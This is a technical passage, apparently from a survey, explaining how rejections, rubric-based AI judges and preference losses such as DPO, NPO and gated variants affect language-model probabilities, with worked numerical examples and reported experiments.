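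A rubric contains much more information than the score it produces. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that verdicts on each criterion determine which of two responses wins, but you can't tell from the winner which criteria either response met. The policy receives one number for its whole response. The rubric includes the 150-unit dose, but the policy can learn it from the scores only if one of its own responses happens to recommend it.

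### Prohibitions and prescriptions

A developer who dislikes moralizing could tell the judge to enforce "do not lecture" or "state the risk once". A response that keeps returning to the risk breaks both rules, but one that never mentions it breaks only the second. The second rule therefore describes a good response to the judge, though the policy still receives only a score.

Prohibitions can also confuse a judge about what counts as a yes. *LexRubric* (2026), a set of rubrics for legal tasks, explains at length that a negative criterion is "met" when the fault is present and the response should lose points. *Rubrics as Rewards* and *V-Rubrics* avoid the problem by rewording pitfalls, for example as "The response avoids misinformation", so that a yes is always good. A single grade can also combine several prohibitions. A judging prompt in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*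 (2026) rates refusals from 1 to 5 and gives a 5, the worst rating, to responses that scold the user, end the conversation or refuse even related safe requests, so the rating doesn't show which of these happened.

In *C3AI*, Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested how the wording of principles affects a judge. They had a small model, Llama-3-8B, choose between two responses in 1,800 conversations under each of 185 principles, and compared its choices with people's. The odds of a match were 27% higher for principles about what a response should contain than for those about what it should avoid. The difference is modest, since a judge that matched people 55% of the time under the negative principles would match them about 61% of the time under the positive ones.

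The researchers sorted existing principles into positive and negative, so they mostly compared different rules rather than two wordings of the same rule. The principle against giving financial advice matched people's choices only 51.3% of the time, probably because few of the conversations involved financial advice. A more direct test would have one judge apply the same rule in both forms to the same responses. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) proposes a similar test for people and suggests that "AI should be honest" and "AI should not deceive users" would probably get different levels of support.

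Kyrychenko and colleagues also trained models on choices made under Anthropic's principles, and there the pattern seemed to reverse. One model beat its baseline 62.7% of the time when the judge applied a principle against aggression, but only 24.7% of the time when the principle was about putting humanity first. However, its lowest rate, 23.3%, was for another negative principle, about ethical sensitivity. The negative principles that worked well tended to be concrete and the positive ones that failed tended to be abstract, so concreteness could explain the results just as well as negative or positive wording.

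*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) argues that Constitutional AI works because its principles are mainly prohibitions, each of which a judge can check with a yes or no. This argument fits Sparrow's rule model better, because the judge in Bai and colleagues' second stage compared two responses and didn't check either for violations.

### How well judges detect bad responses

AI judges tend to be better at approving good responses than at rejecting bad ones. *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) found that judges recognized more than 96% of valid outputs but fewer than 25% of invalid ones. If a judge with exactly those rates evaluates 80 good responses and 20 bad ones, it approves about 77 of the good ones and 15 of the bad ones. Its accuracy is 82%, even though it misses three quarters of the bad responses. Jain and colleagues reduce the problem by using several judges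 and letting a minority of them veto a response.

Developers can correct the overall count if they know the judge's error rates. *Catching One in Five* (2026), which studies agents that carry out transactions for users, recommends a standard statistical correction:

true share of bad responses = (share rejected − f) / (s − f)

Here s is the share of bad responses that the judge correctly rejects, and f is the share of good ones that it wrongly rejects. In the example, the judge rejects 8.2% of responses, s is 0.25 and f is 0.04, so the formula correctly gives 20% as the share of responses that are bad. The estimate helps with measuring quality but not with training, where the developer needs to know which responses are bad.

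AI judges don't always lean towards approval. In *UDHRBench* (2026), which tests judgements about human rights against human labels, Grok and Gemini missed violations more often than they wrongly reported them, while ChatGPT did the opposite. In one setting, another model, Fanar, missed about 20 violations for every one it wrongly reported. For *SecRespond* (2026), a security expert graded AI agents' responses to simulated break-ins on 60 precise checkpoints. The AI judges' scores correlated at 0.96 with the expert's and were slightly stricter. In *ResearchRubrics* (2025), judges agreed with people more on mandatory criteria than on optional ones, and disagreed with them somewhat more about the quality of citations.

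Strong models still wrongly approve some responses and wrongly reject others. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) describes how GPT-5.4 approved some code because it found a few tests in the required form and missed others that broke the rule. Claude Opus 4.7 rejected an answer that described a suitable safeguard because the answer hadn't explicitly called it necessary. Judges can also be consistent but biased. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 judges and found that many gave stable verdicts but were strongly influenced by the order of the responses. It also found that the preference for longer answers seen in earlier judges had almost disappeared.

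A judge's errors do more harm when a model trains on its verdicts. Mahmoud and colleagues compared several judges with a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. On medical criteria, GPT-5 wrongly gave credit in 4.4% of cases and wrongly withheld it in 3.0%. For the weaker GPT-4o-mini, the figures were 10.3% and 6.8%. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter model with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The panel unanimously rejected 39% of the model's newly credited criteria early in training and 65% by the end. With a stronger judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%.

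Many of these mistakes resembled the lenient reading of answer A. The judge gave credit when a response met only part of a criterion, implied a claim without stating it, or covered roughly the right topic.

A reliable judge still can't reject a response for a fault that the rubric leaves out. After training with the stronger judge, the panel preferred the new model on 85.8% of medical prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when it didn't. The new model's answers were more complete, but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. Mahmoud and colleagues found that 90.2% of the rubrics' weight went to things a response should contain, and 8.6% to errors and other things it should avoid. During training, the model went from satisfying 27.6% of the first kind of criteria to 42.5%, while its share of the second kind fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. They caution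 that this correlation doesn't prove the imbalance caused the decline.

Adding more negative criteria may not be enough to solve this problem. When Gunjal and colleagues removed all the negative criteria, called pitfalls, from their rubrics, the trained model scored 37.2% on a medical benchmark, the same as with the pitfalls included. They suggest that the language model that wrote the pitfalls was poor at predicting which mistakes the trained model would make.

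## What does training do to the probability of a rejected response?

Training mostly handles thumbs-downs, lost comparisons, failed checks and judges' verdicts in the same way, by lowering the policy's log-probability of the rejected response. Since the probabilities of all responses to a prompt sum to one, the same update also changes the probabilities of responses that nobody judged.

### One rejection, step by step

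Call the rejected answer k. The softmax gives it the log-probability

log p(k) = z_k − log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The derivative with respect to the answer's own logit is 1 − p(k). With respect to any other logit zⱼ, it is −p(j). To lower the log-probability, training moves each logit in the direction opposite to its derivative. With a step size of η, this means that

- z_k falls by η(1 − p(k)),
- every other zⱼ rises by η p(j).

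Suppose a user rejects "Sydney" as the capital of Australia, and training makes one update with a step size of 1.

| Response | Probability before | Change in logit | Probability after | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | 0.50 | −0.50 | 0.32 | −35% |
| Canberra | 0.30 | +0.30 | 0.43 | +44% |
| Melbourne | 0.15 | +0.15 | 0.19 | +24% |
| "I don't know" | 0.05 | +0.05 | 0.06 | +12% |

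"Canberra" receives about three quarters of the probability that "Sydney" loses. It was already the most probable of the remaining answers, but it also gains the most relative to its starting probability. If the remaining answers had shared the lost probability in proportion to their starting probabilities, each would have grown by 35%.

The update depends only on the current probabilities, so it most helps the likeliest remaining answer, whether or not that answer is right. If "Canberra" and "Melbourne" swap starting probabilities, the same rejection raises "Melbourne" from 0.30 to 0.43 and "Canberra" from 0.15 to 0.19. An equally large step that directly raises the log-probability of "Canberra" would take it from 0.15 to 0.38 and make it the most likely answer.

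### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, call this the squeezing effect. For a simple softmax classifier, they prove that one such update always lowers the probability of the rejected option and always raises that of the most likely other option. Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, gives an intuition for the second result. The probability of "Sydney" is a fraction, so training can reduce it by shrinking the numerator or by enlarging the denominator, which sums the exponentiated logits of all the answers. Exponentials grow faster the larger they are, so a given increase in a logit enlarges the sum most when it goes to the largest remaining one.

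Repeating the update strengthens the effect.

| Updates | Sydney | Canberra | Melbourne | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.43 | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.04 | 0.75 | 0.17 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 0.002 | 0.93 | 0.06 | 0.01 |

After the third update, "I don't know" is less likely than it was at the start, and the probability of "Melbourne" has begun to fall too, although nobody rejected either response.

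Ren and Sutherland identify two conditions that make squeezing worse: a distribution that is already concentrated on a few options, and a rejected option that was already unlikely. Both follow from the update rule. For a small step, another answer j gains probability only if

p(j) + p(k) > Σᵢ p(i)²

In the original example, the sum on the right is 0.365. When the user rejects "Sydney", p(k) is 0.50, so every other answer gains. When the user rejects "I don't know", p(k) is only 0.05, so only answers with a probability above 0.315 gain, and "Sydney" is the only one. One update with a step size of 1 then lowers "I don't know" from 0.05 to 0.01, "Canberra" from 0.30 to 0.28 and "Melbourne" from 0.15 to 0.12. Penalising an honest but unlikely answer has made the model more confident in a wrong one, "Sydney", which rises from 0.50 to 0.58, about twice as much as "I don't know" fell.

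A concentrated distribution has the same effect because it makes the sum of squared probabilities large. If one answer has a probability of 0.9, the sum is at least 0.81, and rejecting any unlikely answer lowers the probability of nearly every answer except the most likely one. Pretrained language models often give a single next token a probability this high.

### Why the bare objective can ruin a model

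The update above does not stop or shrink on its own once the user's complaint has been dealt with. When "Sydney" is very unlikely and "Canberra" nearly certain, each further step still lowers the "Sydney" logit by about 1 and raises the "Canberra" logit by about 1, so the log-probability of "Sydney" falls by about 2 every time.

This would do little harm if the four logits were separate, but a language model computes all its logits from shared parameters. Its last layer multiplies a feature vector, a list of numbers that represents the text so far, by a set of weights for each token. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (Tomihari, 2026) measured how similar these vectors are across different texts. The average similarity was 0.61 for one small model and 0.66 for another, where 1 means that two vectors point the same way. When the vectors are this similar, changing a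 token's weights in one context also affects its logit in many others. Lowering the logit for "Sydney" as an answer about capitals can therefore also lower it as an answer about the location of the Opera House, unless changes elsewhere in the network compensate.

In *Negative Preference Optimization*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) show what happens when the updates continue. They studied unlearning, which means making a model forget part of its training data. As with thumbs-down feedback, the data for this contain prompts and responses to avoid, but no responses to replace them. They used a benchmark with 20 questions and answers on each of 200 invented authors. They started from a 7-billion-parameter Llama model that had learned about all the authors, and tried to make it behave as if it had never seen some of them.

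Lowering the log-probability of the unwanted answers worked only briefly. In the easiest task, forgetting 1% of the authors, the model came closest to the goal after six updates and then quickly moved away from it. When the task was to forget 5% of the authors, the model's general abilities soon fell to zero and it produced gibberish. Zhang and colleagues call this catastrophic collapse. A developer could stop training early, but the researchers found that the best time to stop varied from case to case without a clear pattern.

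### Unlikelihood training and the Cringe loss

Developers can avoid the endless push by choosing a loss whose updates shrink as the rejected response becomes rare. An early example is unlikelihood training, which Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, developed to stop language models from repeating themselves. When their model always chose the most likely next token, 43% of the short phrases in its text were repeats, compared with 0.5% in human text. Their loss for an unwanted token with probability p is

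L = −log(1 − p)

Its minimum is zero, when p is zero. Its derivatives give the same update as before, multiplied by p / (1 − p). For "Sydney" at 0.50 this factor is 1, so the first update is identical to the one in the table. At 0.05 the factor is 0.05, and at 0.005 it is 0.005.

Welleck and colleagues identified unwanted tokens automatically, without human labels. In one version, they penalised tokens that had already appeared in the text, except where the human author repeated one. In a second, they penalised repeated phrases in the model's own writing. They always combined the penalty with ordinary training on human text, which also trained the model to predict the token that should come next.

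The loss doesn't choose a replacement for the unwanted token, whereas the Cringe loss, which Meta used for BlenderBot's rejected messages, does. Adolphs, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *The CRINGE Loss*, point out that a dataset of bad responses usually doesn't include the token that should have appeared instead. Their method draws one at random from the model's own top predictions, leaving out the rejected token. If s⁻ is the logit of the rejected token and s⁺ that of the replacement, the loss is

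L = log(1 + exp(s⁻ − s⁺))

This is the Bradley–Terry loss with logits as the scores, so it raises the preferred response's logit and lowers the rejected response's logit equally. The effect weakens as the preferred logit moves further above the rejected one.

In the running example, the method would draw "Canberra" 60% of the time, "Melbourne" 30% and "I don't know" 10%. With a step size of 1, an update on "Canberra" raises its probability from 0.30 to 0.55, while an update on "Melbourne" raises its probability from 0.15 to 0.36 and makes it the most likely answer. Adolphs and colleagues describe the model as an "approximate oracle" for the missing token, so the method's success depends on how accurate that approximation is. They also trained on ordinary good examples, and had a classifier label new responses from the model for a second round of training. The resulting model did better than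 the alternatives they tried, including unlikelihood training, at avoiding toxic replies and contradictions and in open-ended conversation.

### DPO's two pushes

With preference pairs, the replacement comes from the data. The method in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) starts from the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty. Solving it for the reward gives

reward = β × [log(probability under the policy) − log(probability under the reference model)] + c(x)

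The term in brackets is the implied reward that KTO also uses. The prompt's constant c(x) cancels in the Bradley–Terry formula, as it does for a reward model. With r_w as the implied reward of the preferred response and r_l as that of the dispreferred one, the loss for a pair is

L = −log σ(β(r_w − r_l))

The policy therefore plays the part of the reward model. Let a = σ(β(r_w − r_l)), the probability that the policy's implied rewards assign to the annotator's choice. The gradient has two parts:

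∇L = −β(1 − a) ∇log π(y_w) + β(1 − a) ∇log π(y_l)

Here π(y_w) and π(y_l) are the policy's probabilities for the preferred and dispreferred responses. Because training moves against the gradient, the first part raises the log-probability of the preferred response and the second lowers the log-probability of the dispreferred response. Both parts have the same weight, β(1 − a), which shrinks as the gap between the implied rewards grows. With β at 0.1, the factor 1 − a is 0.5 at the start of training, 0.12 when the gap is 20 and 0.007 when it is 50.

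The weight DPO gives a pair of responses depends on how much their relative probability has changed since training began, not on how likely either one is. DPO therefore starts by penalising a dispreferred response with full weight even if it came from another model and had almost no probability to begin with. Such a low starting probability is one of the conditions under which squeezing is worst.

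For a single choice between four answers, including the preferred response in training would prevent the problem. If the annotator prefers "Canberra" to "Sydney", the second part of the gradient raises every other logit in proportion to its probability, and the first part lowers them by the same amounts. These changes cancel, so the logit for "Canberra" rises and the logit for "Sydney" falls by the same amount. If that amount is 0.5, the probability of "Canberra" rises from 0.30 to about 0.50 and that of "Sydney" falls from 0.50 to about 0.30, while the probabilities of "Melbourne" and "I don't know" stay about the same.

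Ren explains that this doesn't last in longer responses because the cancellation requires both pushes to act on the same next-token distribution. Once the preferred and dispreferred responses differ, their later tokens follow different text, and squeezing can build up over the rest of the response. In a small simulation with a vocabulary of 16 tokens, he trained a model on random sequences. Training on the preferred sequences alone flattened the model's predictions. Adding equally strong pushes against other random sequences made the predictions more concentrated, even though neither set contained a pattern to learn.

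### Keeping only the negative half

Negative preference optimisation (NPO), the method that Zhang and colleagues propose against collapse, is DPO without the preferred response. Deleting r_w from the loss and rescaling gives

L = −(2/β) log σ(−βr)

where r is the implied reward of the rejected response. The loss can't fall below zero. Its gradient is that of the bare objective multiplied by 2σ(βr). With β at 0.1, this weight is 1 at the start, 0.24 when the implied reward has fallen to −20 and 0.01 at −50. If the response has become more likely than it was under the reference model, the weight rises above 1, whereas KTO's weight would shrink. A smaller β makes the weight fade more slowly, and as β approaches zero, NPO turns back into the bare objective.

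Zhang and colleagues prove that, for a simple classifier, the bare objective moves the model away from its starting point in proportion to the number of updates. With NPO, the distance grows only with the logarithm of that number. NPO greatly delays the damage but, like the bare objective, has no built-in stopping point.

On the benchmark of invented authors, forgetting counted as successful if a statistical test couldn't clearly distinguish the model's behaviour from that of a model that had never seen the data. When the task was to forget 5% of the authors, only versions of NPO passed. At 10%, the only method that passed and kept most of the model's general ability was NPO combined with ordinary training on the remaining authors. With adjusted weights, this combination also worked at 90%.

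The model gave fluent but wrong answers about the forgotten authors. That is fine for unlearning, which aims to remove a fact, but a user who rejects "Sydney" wants the right city. The ordinary training examples also improved forgetting, up to a point. Zhang and colleagues suspect that these examples kept the answers sensible in form while NPO removed the particular facts. If so, the negative examples relied on positive ones even when the only goal was to forget.

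### Where the probability goes in real models

Ren and Sutherland looked for squeezing in models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They trained the models with DPO on 5,000 preference pairs written in advance by people or other models. For 500 of the prompts, they regularly measured the log-probabilities of many responses, including the two in the pair, rewordings of both, and unrelated sentences. During DPO, all of these responses became less likely, even the preferred one.

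To find which tokens had gained probability, the researchers went through each preferred response and, at every position, recorded the token to which the model gave the highest probability given the preceding text. The average log-probability of these sequences rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data. Ordinary training on the preferred responses had produced a smaller rise for those responses, from −130 to −90.

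The favoured tokens don't have to form a good response, or even a grammatical one. Ren reproduces an output from a DPO-trained model that repeatedly thanks the user "for using me", and another that keeps repeating questions beginning "What if it makes you". Squeezing could explain such loops, since a model that assigns more and more probability to common phrases is less likely to move on from them, but the experiments don't establish that it is the only cause.

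If low starting probabilities make squeezing worse, it should help to make rejected responses more likely before penalising them. Ren and Sutherland tested this by training a model to imitate both responses in each pair before applying DPO as usual. ChatGPT and Claude 3 judged its answers against those of a model that had imitated only the preferred responses. Before DPO, the model trained on both responses won 47% of the comparisons with either judge. After four rounds of DPO, it won 69% with ChatGPT as judge and 60% with Claude, and the other responses they tracked lost probability more slowly. Ren warns against using this method when the rejected responses are harmful, because the later penalty may not fully undo the imitation. Using responses that the model has just written has a similar effect, since the model usually already gives them a high probability.

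A different solution is to penalise unlikely responses less. In *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025), who work on models that also read images, argue that DPO's own weight fades too late. When a is between 0.8 and 0.99, the model already separates the pair well, but the remaining push against an improbable response can still do damage. They multiply the dispreferred response's implied reward by a "cooling weight" that approaches zero when the average log-probability of the response's tokens is very low. On one test of image understanding, ordinary DPO left a model's score unchanged at 84.9, while their method raised it to 89.6. Their method also changed the training before DPO and used fresher rejected responses, but after further tests they attribute most of the gain to the cooling weight.

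Wang and colleagues question how much the analysis of one update explains about a whole training run. They collected the responses that a model gave at the end of training, then checked whether the positive and negative parts of earlier updates had moved the model towards those responses. With NPO, the negative updates did so throughout. With DPO, on prompts like those in training, the positive part accounted for most of the movement and the negative part had no clear direction. On a related but different set of prompts, the negative part moved the model away from the final responses early on and towards them later. In PPO and GRPO, the negative part mostly offset the positive part. The final responses aren't necessarily good, so these results don't show whether the model improved. They suggest that squeezing best describes training on rejections alone, and that its effect is less predictable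 when a model also learns from good responses.

### Every token shares the blame

So far, each answer has been treated as a single option, but a real response is a sequence of tokens. Its log-probability is the sum of theirs, so training that lowers it pushes down the probability of every token. If the model wrote "The capital of Australia is Sydney", the penalty applies to "The", "capital" and "Australia" as well as to "Sydney". Reinforcement learning with automatic checks usually works this way too. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) describes giving every token of an incorrect response the same reward of −1.

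However, the same reward can change a token's logit by different amounts, depending on the token's current probability and on the loss. The table shows how far the logit falls for a step size of 1.

| Probability of the token | Lowering its log-probability | Unlikelihood training | Lowering its probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

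Zhu and colleagues analyse the loss in the last column and see its small push against confident tokens as an advantage, because a wrong answer contains plenty of ordinary grammar that the model should keep. In "The capital of Australia is Sydney", the word "is" may have a probability of 0.99 and "Sydney" 0.50, so the penalty hardly affects "is" but pushes much harder against "Sydney". Unlikelihood training instead pushes hardest against the most confident tokens. That suits a loss aimed at particular repeated words, but would be risky if applied to every word of a wrong answer.

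The penalty in the last column is also small for unlikely tokens. GRPO's loss doesn't have this protection for each sample, but the model rarely writes a token with a probability of 0.01, so the average push against it is about as small. Zhu and colleagues add that the penalties stop when the model no longer makes the mistake, because it produces no new wrong answers to penalize. Training on a stored dataset has neither safeguard, since the same improbable response can appear on every pass. The bare objective then lowers the logit of a token with a probability of 0.01 by 0.99.

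Tokens with middling probabilities have no such protection, whether they are right or wrong. Suppose the model starts its answer with "The" 60% of the time and with "Australia's" 30% of the time. The penalty lowers the logit of "The" by 0.40, almost as much as the 0.50 for "Sydney". Part of the update therefore makes the model more likely to say "Australia's capital is Sydney", which lowers the probability of the rejected response without correcting the mistake. If training also rewards correct answers that begin with "The", those rewards can offset the penalty on "The" over many samples, leaving most of the penalty on "Sydney". If training uses only rejected answers, nothing offsets the penalty on the harmless words.

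The same problem affects longer solutions, where a correct first step may be followed by an arithmetic error near the end. Ren describes a method for GRPO that reduces the penalty on the tokens in wrong answers where it most limits the probability of correct answers to the same question. With this change, the correct answers gained more probability and average scores on mathematics tests improved.

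## Why can the preferred response become less likely as well?

Losses for preference pairs reward a wider gap between the two responses' log-probabilities, but they don't require the preferred response to become more likely. Suppose both responses in a pair start with a log-probability of −100, and DPO trains the policy with β = 0.1.

| Preferred response | Dispreferred response | Gap | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
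| −100 → −93 | −100 → −100 | 7 | 0.40 |
| −100 → −102 | −100 → −109 | 7 | 0.40 |

The loss starts at 0.69 and falls by the same amount in both rows, but in the second row the preferred response has become about seven times less likely.

Real training often resembles the second row. In *Gradient-Gated DPO*, Mouiche and Bahi (2026) trained a 410-million-parameter model on Anthropic's preference pairs. The gap grew by 14.45, but only because the dispreferred responses lost 26.35 in log-probability while the preferred ones lost 11.90. A fall of 11.90 makes a response about 150,000 times less likely. A developer who tracks only the gap would see steady progress. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) makes this point about a common accuracy measure, which counts how often training has raised the preferred response relative to the other. A high score doesn't show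 that the model now writes better responses.

### Preferring "No" to "Never"

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, named this effect likelihood displacement and looked for the simplest case in which it occurs. They used prompts that contain a statement and ask the model to say, in a single token, whether it agrees. They first trained each model to imitate the preferred answers, then applied DPO to one randomly chosen prompt, and repeated this with ten prompts.

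| Model | Preferred over | Probability of the preferred token, at the start and at its lowest | Tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.96, 0.27 | Other forms of "Yes" |
| OLMo-1B | "No" over "Never" | 0.85, 0.01 | Another form of "No", and "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | "No" over "Never" | 0.65, 0.44 | Other forms of "No", and "yes", "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.99, 0.03 | Other forms of "Yes" |
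| Llama-3-8B | "Sure" over "Yes" | 0.98, 0.39 | Other forms of "Sure", and "Maybe", "No", "Never" |

Razin and colleagues call displacement benign when the responses that gain probability are as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic when they are much worse. Moving probability from "Yes" to "yes" is benign, but moving it from "No" to "Yes" reverses the answer. In their experiments, reversals occurred when the two responses in a pair had similar meanings. They also occurred without the initial imitation training, and with IPO, another pair loss, which aims for a fixed gap between the two responses.

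In the earlier example with four answers about Australia's capital, each answer had its own logit, so a preference for "Canberra" could only make "Canberra" more likely. In a language model, each logit is the dot product of the token's weight vector and h, the model's representation of the text so far. To favour "No" over "Never", training moves h in the direction of the "No" vector minus the "Never" vector. This also raises the logits of all other tokens whose vectors point that way.

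Suppose each vector has just two numbers, one for how affirmative a word is and one for how emphatic it is. The difference between "No" and "Never" is (1, −1), and the table below shows one step of size 1 in that direction.

| Token | Vector | Change in logit | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | (−1, 0) | −1 | 0.85 | 0.53 |
| Never | (−2, 1) | −3 | 0.05 | 0.004 |
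| Yes | (1, 0) | +1 | 0.10 | 0.46 |

"Never" is a stronger "No", so the direction from "Never" to "No" also points towards "Yes". The loss improves because "No" is now 126 times as likely as "Never", up from 17 times. The illustration leaves out the changes that training makes to the token vectors, which make "No" more likely. Razin and colleagues include these changes in their analysis as well, and find that the preferred token's probability tends to fall more when its vector is more closely aligned with the dispreferred token's.

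### The CHES score

In longer responses, the representations matter too. Let H⁺ be the sum of the model's representations at every position of the preferred response, and H⁻ the same sum for the dispreferred one. Razin and colleagues define the centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES, as

CHES = H⁺ · H⁻ − ‖H⁺‖²

The first term measures how much the two sums point in the same direction, and the second subtracts the preferred response's similarity to itself. The score is zero if the sums are identical and negative if they are unrelated. It is positive when H⁻ points in a similar direction to H⁺ and is the longer vector, which often happens when the dispreferred response has more tokens. A higher score predicts a larger fall in the preferred response's likelihood.

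The derivation assumes that training can adjust each representation separately, which isn't true of a real network, so the researchers tested the prediction. They sorted a popular preference dataset by CHES score, took a group of 512 pairs from each of five points in the ranking, and trained a model on each group. The higher the group's score, the more the likelihood of the preferred responses fell, and in the lowest group it rose. Two simpler measures, the number of edits needed to turn one response into the other and the similarity of their final representations, didn't predict the drops in likelihood.

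### Training a model to refuse less

Razin and colleagues then trained two chat models, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to refuse unsafe requests. Each model wrote two responses to every request, and a judge model labelled each response as a refusal or not. If only one response was a refusal, it became the preferred one. Otherwise, a reward model picked between the two. After DPO, Gemma's refusal rate on the training requests fell from 80.5% to 54.8%, and Llama's fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. The rates fell similarly on requests held out from training.

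The data didn't reward helpfulness, and no pair preferred compliance to refusal. The models already refused most of the requests, so in more than 70% of the pairs both responses were refusals. Training penalised one refusal for being slightly worse than the other, and this shifted probability from both refusals to compliance. The responses were on-policy, so sampling from the current model isn't enough to prevent the preferred response from becoming less likely.

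Pairs with two refusals, or with two compliant answers, tended to have higher CHES scores than pairs with one of each. Training on either kind alone also reduced refusals. Running DPO on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores raised the refusal rate instead. Keeping up to 15% also worked, but keeping more made the rate fall again, so the filter has to discard at least 85% of the judgements. Adding a loss term that trains the model to imitate the preferred response also prevented the drop, though it raised refusals less than filtering did.

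### Competing explanations

Limited model capacity, roughly how much a network can represent, is unlikely to be the full explanation for displacement, though some earlier work blamed it. In the experiments on a single prompt, a model with 8 billion parameters had ample capacity to represent one preference between two words. Size also predicts displacement poorly. Using the same Anthropic data on two models of similar size, Mouiche and Bahi found that the preferred responses' log-probability fell by only 0.06 in LLaMA-7B but by 6.24 in Qwen1.5-7B.

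A second explanation, from a 2024 paper by Yuan and colleagues, is gradient entanglement. Let g_w be the gradient of the preferred response's log-probability, which is the direction in which changing the parameters raises it fastest, and g_l the same for the dispreferred response. DPO moves the parameters along g_w − g_l. For a small step, the changes in log-probability are then proportional to

preferred: ‖g_w‖² − g_w · g_l

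dispreferred: g_w · g_l − ‖g_l‖²

The preferred response becomes less likely whenever g_w · g_l is larger than ‖g_w‖². The two gradients don't have to be nearly parallel. If g_w has length 1, g_l has length 3 and the angle between them is 60 degrees, their dot product is 1.5. The log-probability of the preferred response then changes by −0.5 and that of the dispreferred response by −7.5, so the gap widens while both fall. The CHES score has the same form as this condition, with sums of representations in place of gradients, so Razin and colleagues' account is a more specific version of entanglement.

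Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026), in *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, focus instead on the constant that cancels from DPO's loss. This constant keeps the probabilities of all responses summing to one, so without it nothing in the loss preserves the combined probability of the preferred and dispreferred responses. In their example, a model gives responses A, B and C likelihoods of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and the data contain one preference, for B over A. Suppose training cuts A to 0.05 and B to 0.10 and leaves C unchanged. The ratio of B to A rises, as intended, but after the softmax rescales the total to one, B has fallen from 0.3 to 0.22 and C, which nobody judged, has risen to 0.67.

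Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion with a different argument in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*. DPO's derivation penalises drift from the reference model across all possible responses, but they prove that the same loss follows from penalising drift only on responses in the dataset. When the dataset holds two responses per prompt, some response outside it is likely to have at least as high a reward as those in it. Whenever one does, the best policy under the narrower penalty gives every response in the dataset, including the preferred ones, at most 37% (1/e) of its original probability.

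The missing constraint explains why the loss allows both responses to become less likely, but not which pairs will cause this. Similar representations are the better-supported explanation for that, because CHES ranked the groups of pairs correctly before training.

### What the remedies do to the rejected half

| Remedy | Effect on the push against the dispreferred response |
|---|---|
| Extra term for the preferred response | Leaves it unchanged and adds an upward pull on the other response |
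| Fixed total for the pair | Opposes it if the two responses together lose probability |
| Gate or damper | Weakens it once the response is improbable or the gap is wide |
| Different divergence | Lets a smaller fall satisfy the loss |
| Filtering | Removes it, along with the rest of the pair |

Im and colleagues compared the first two on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Their own method, N-DPO, adds the penalty

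λ × [log(the pair's total probability now / its total under the reference model)]²

It adjusts each response's probability for length, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If the total has fallen, the penalty makes both responses more likely, mainly by raising the probability of their least likely tokens. The first results column below shows the length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4, and the second shows the average change on seven tests of knowledge and reasoning.

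| Training | Win rate | Change on general tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | – |
| DPO | 21.7% | −3.3 |
| DPO plus imitation of preferred responses | 4.1% | +0.5 |
| DPOP, which resists falls in the preferred response | 15.9% | +1.4 |
| N-DPO | 25.0% | +3.0 |

N-DPO's win rate was 15% higher than DPO's in relative terms. The two methods with an extra term did worse than no training on the first measure, perhaps because the dataset's preferred responses were weaker than those the model already wrote. On another model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, imitation raised the win rate slightly over no training and gave the best results on the general tests.

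Mouiche and Bahi leave the preferred half alone and multiply the dispreferred response's implied reward by a gate, much like the cooling weight that Zhang, Cai and colleagues used for models that read images. With s as the typical probability of the response's tokens, their standard gate is

g = σ(50 × (s − 0.10))

When s is 0.20, the gate is 0.99 and training proceeds almost as usual. The gate falls to 0.50 when s is 0.10, and to 0.007 when s is near zero. The gate also reduces the gap used in the loss, so the loss keeps acting on the preferred response for longer. On the 410-million-parameter model, the log-probabilities changed as follows.

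| Method | Gap | Preferred responses | Unrelated responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | +14.45 | −11.90 | −27.55 |
| Imitating both responses first, then DPO | +8.86 | −12.20 | −20.27 |
| IPO | +8.48 | −0.95 | −7.82 |
| Cal-DPO | +7.77 | +1.03 | −3.02 |
| DPO with the gate | +8.48 | +1.17 | −1.42 |

The second row shows Ren and Sutherland's remedy for squeezing, which did not help the preferred responses here. Cal-DPO, which ties the implied rewards to fixed targets, mostly fixed the problem without a gate. Gating made the preferred responses more likely in all eight combinations of model and dataset that Mouiche and Bahi tried. AI judges preferred the gated models in 52% to 69% of comparisons, but these covered only 30 prompts, so the evidence that gating improves the model's writing is weak.

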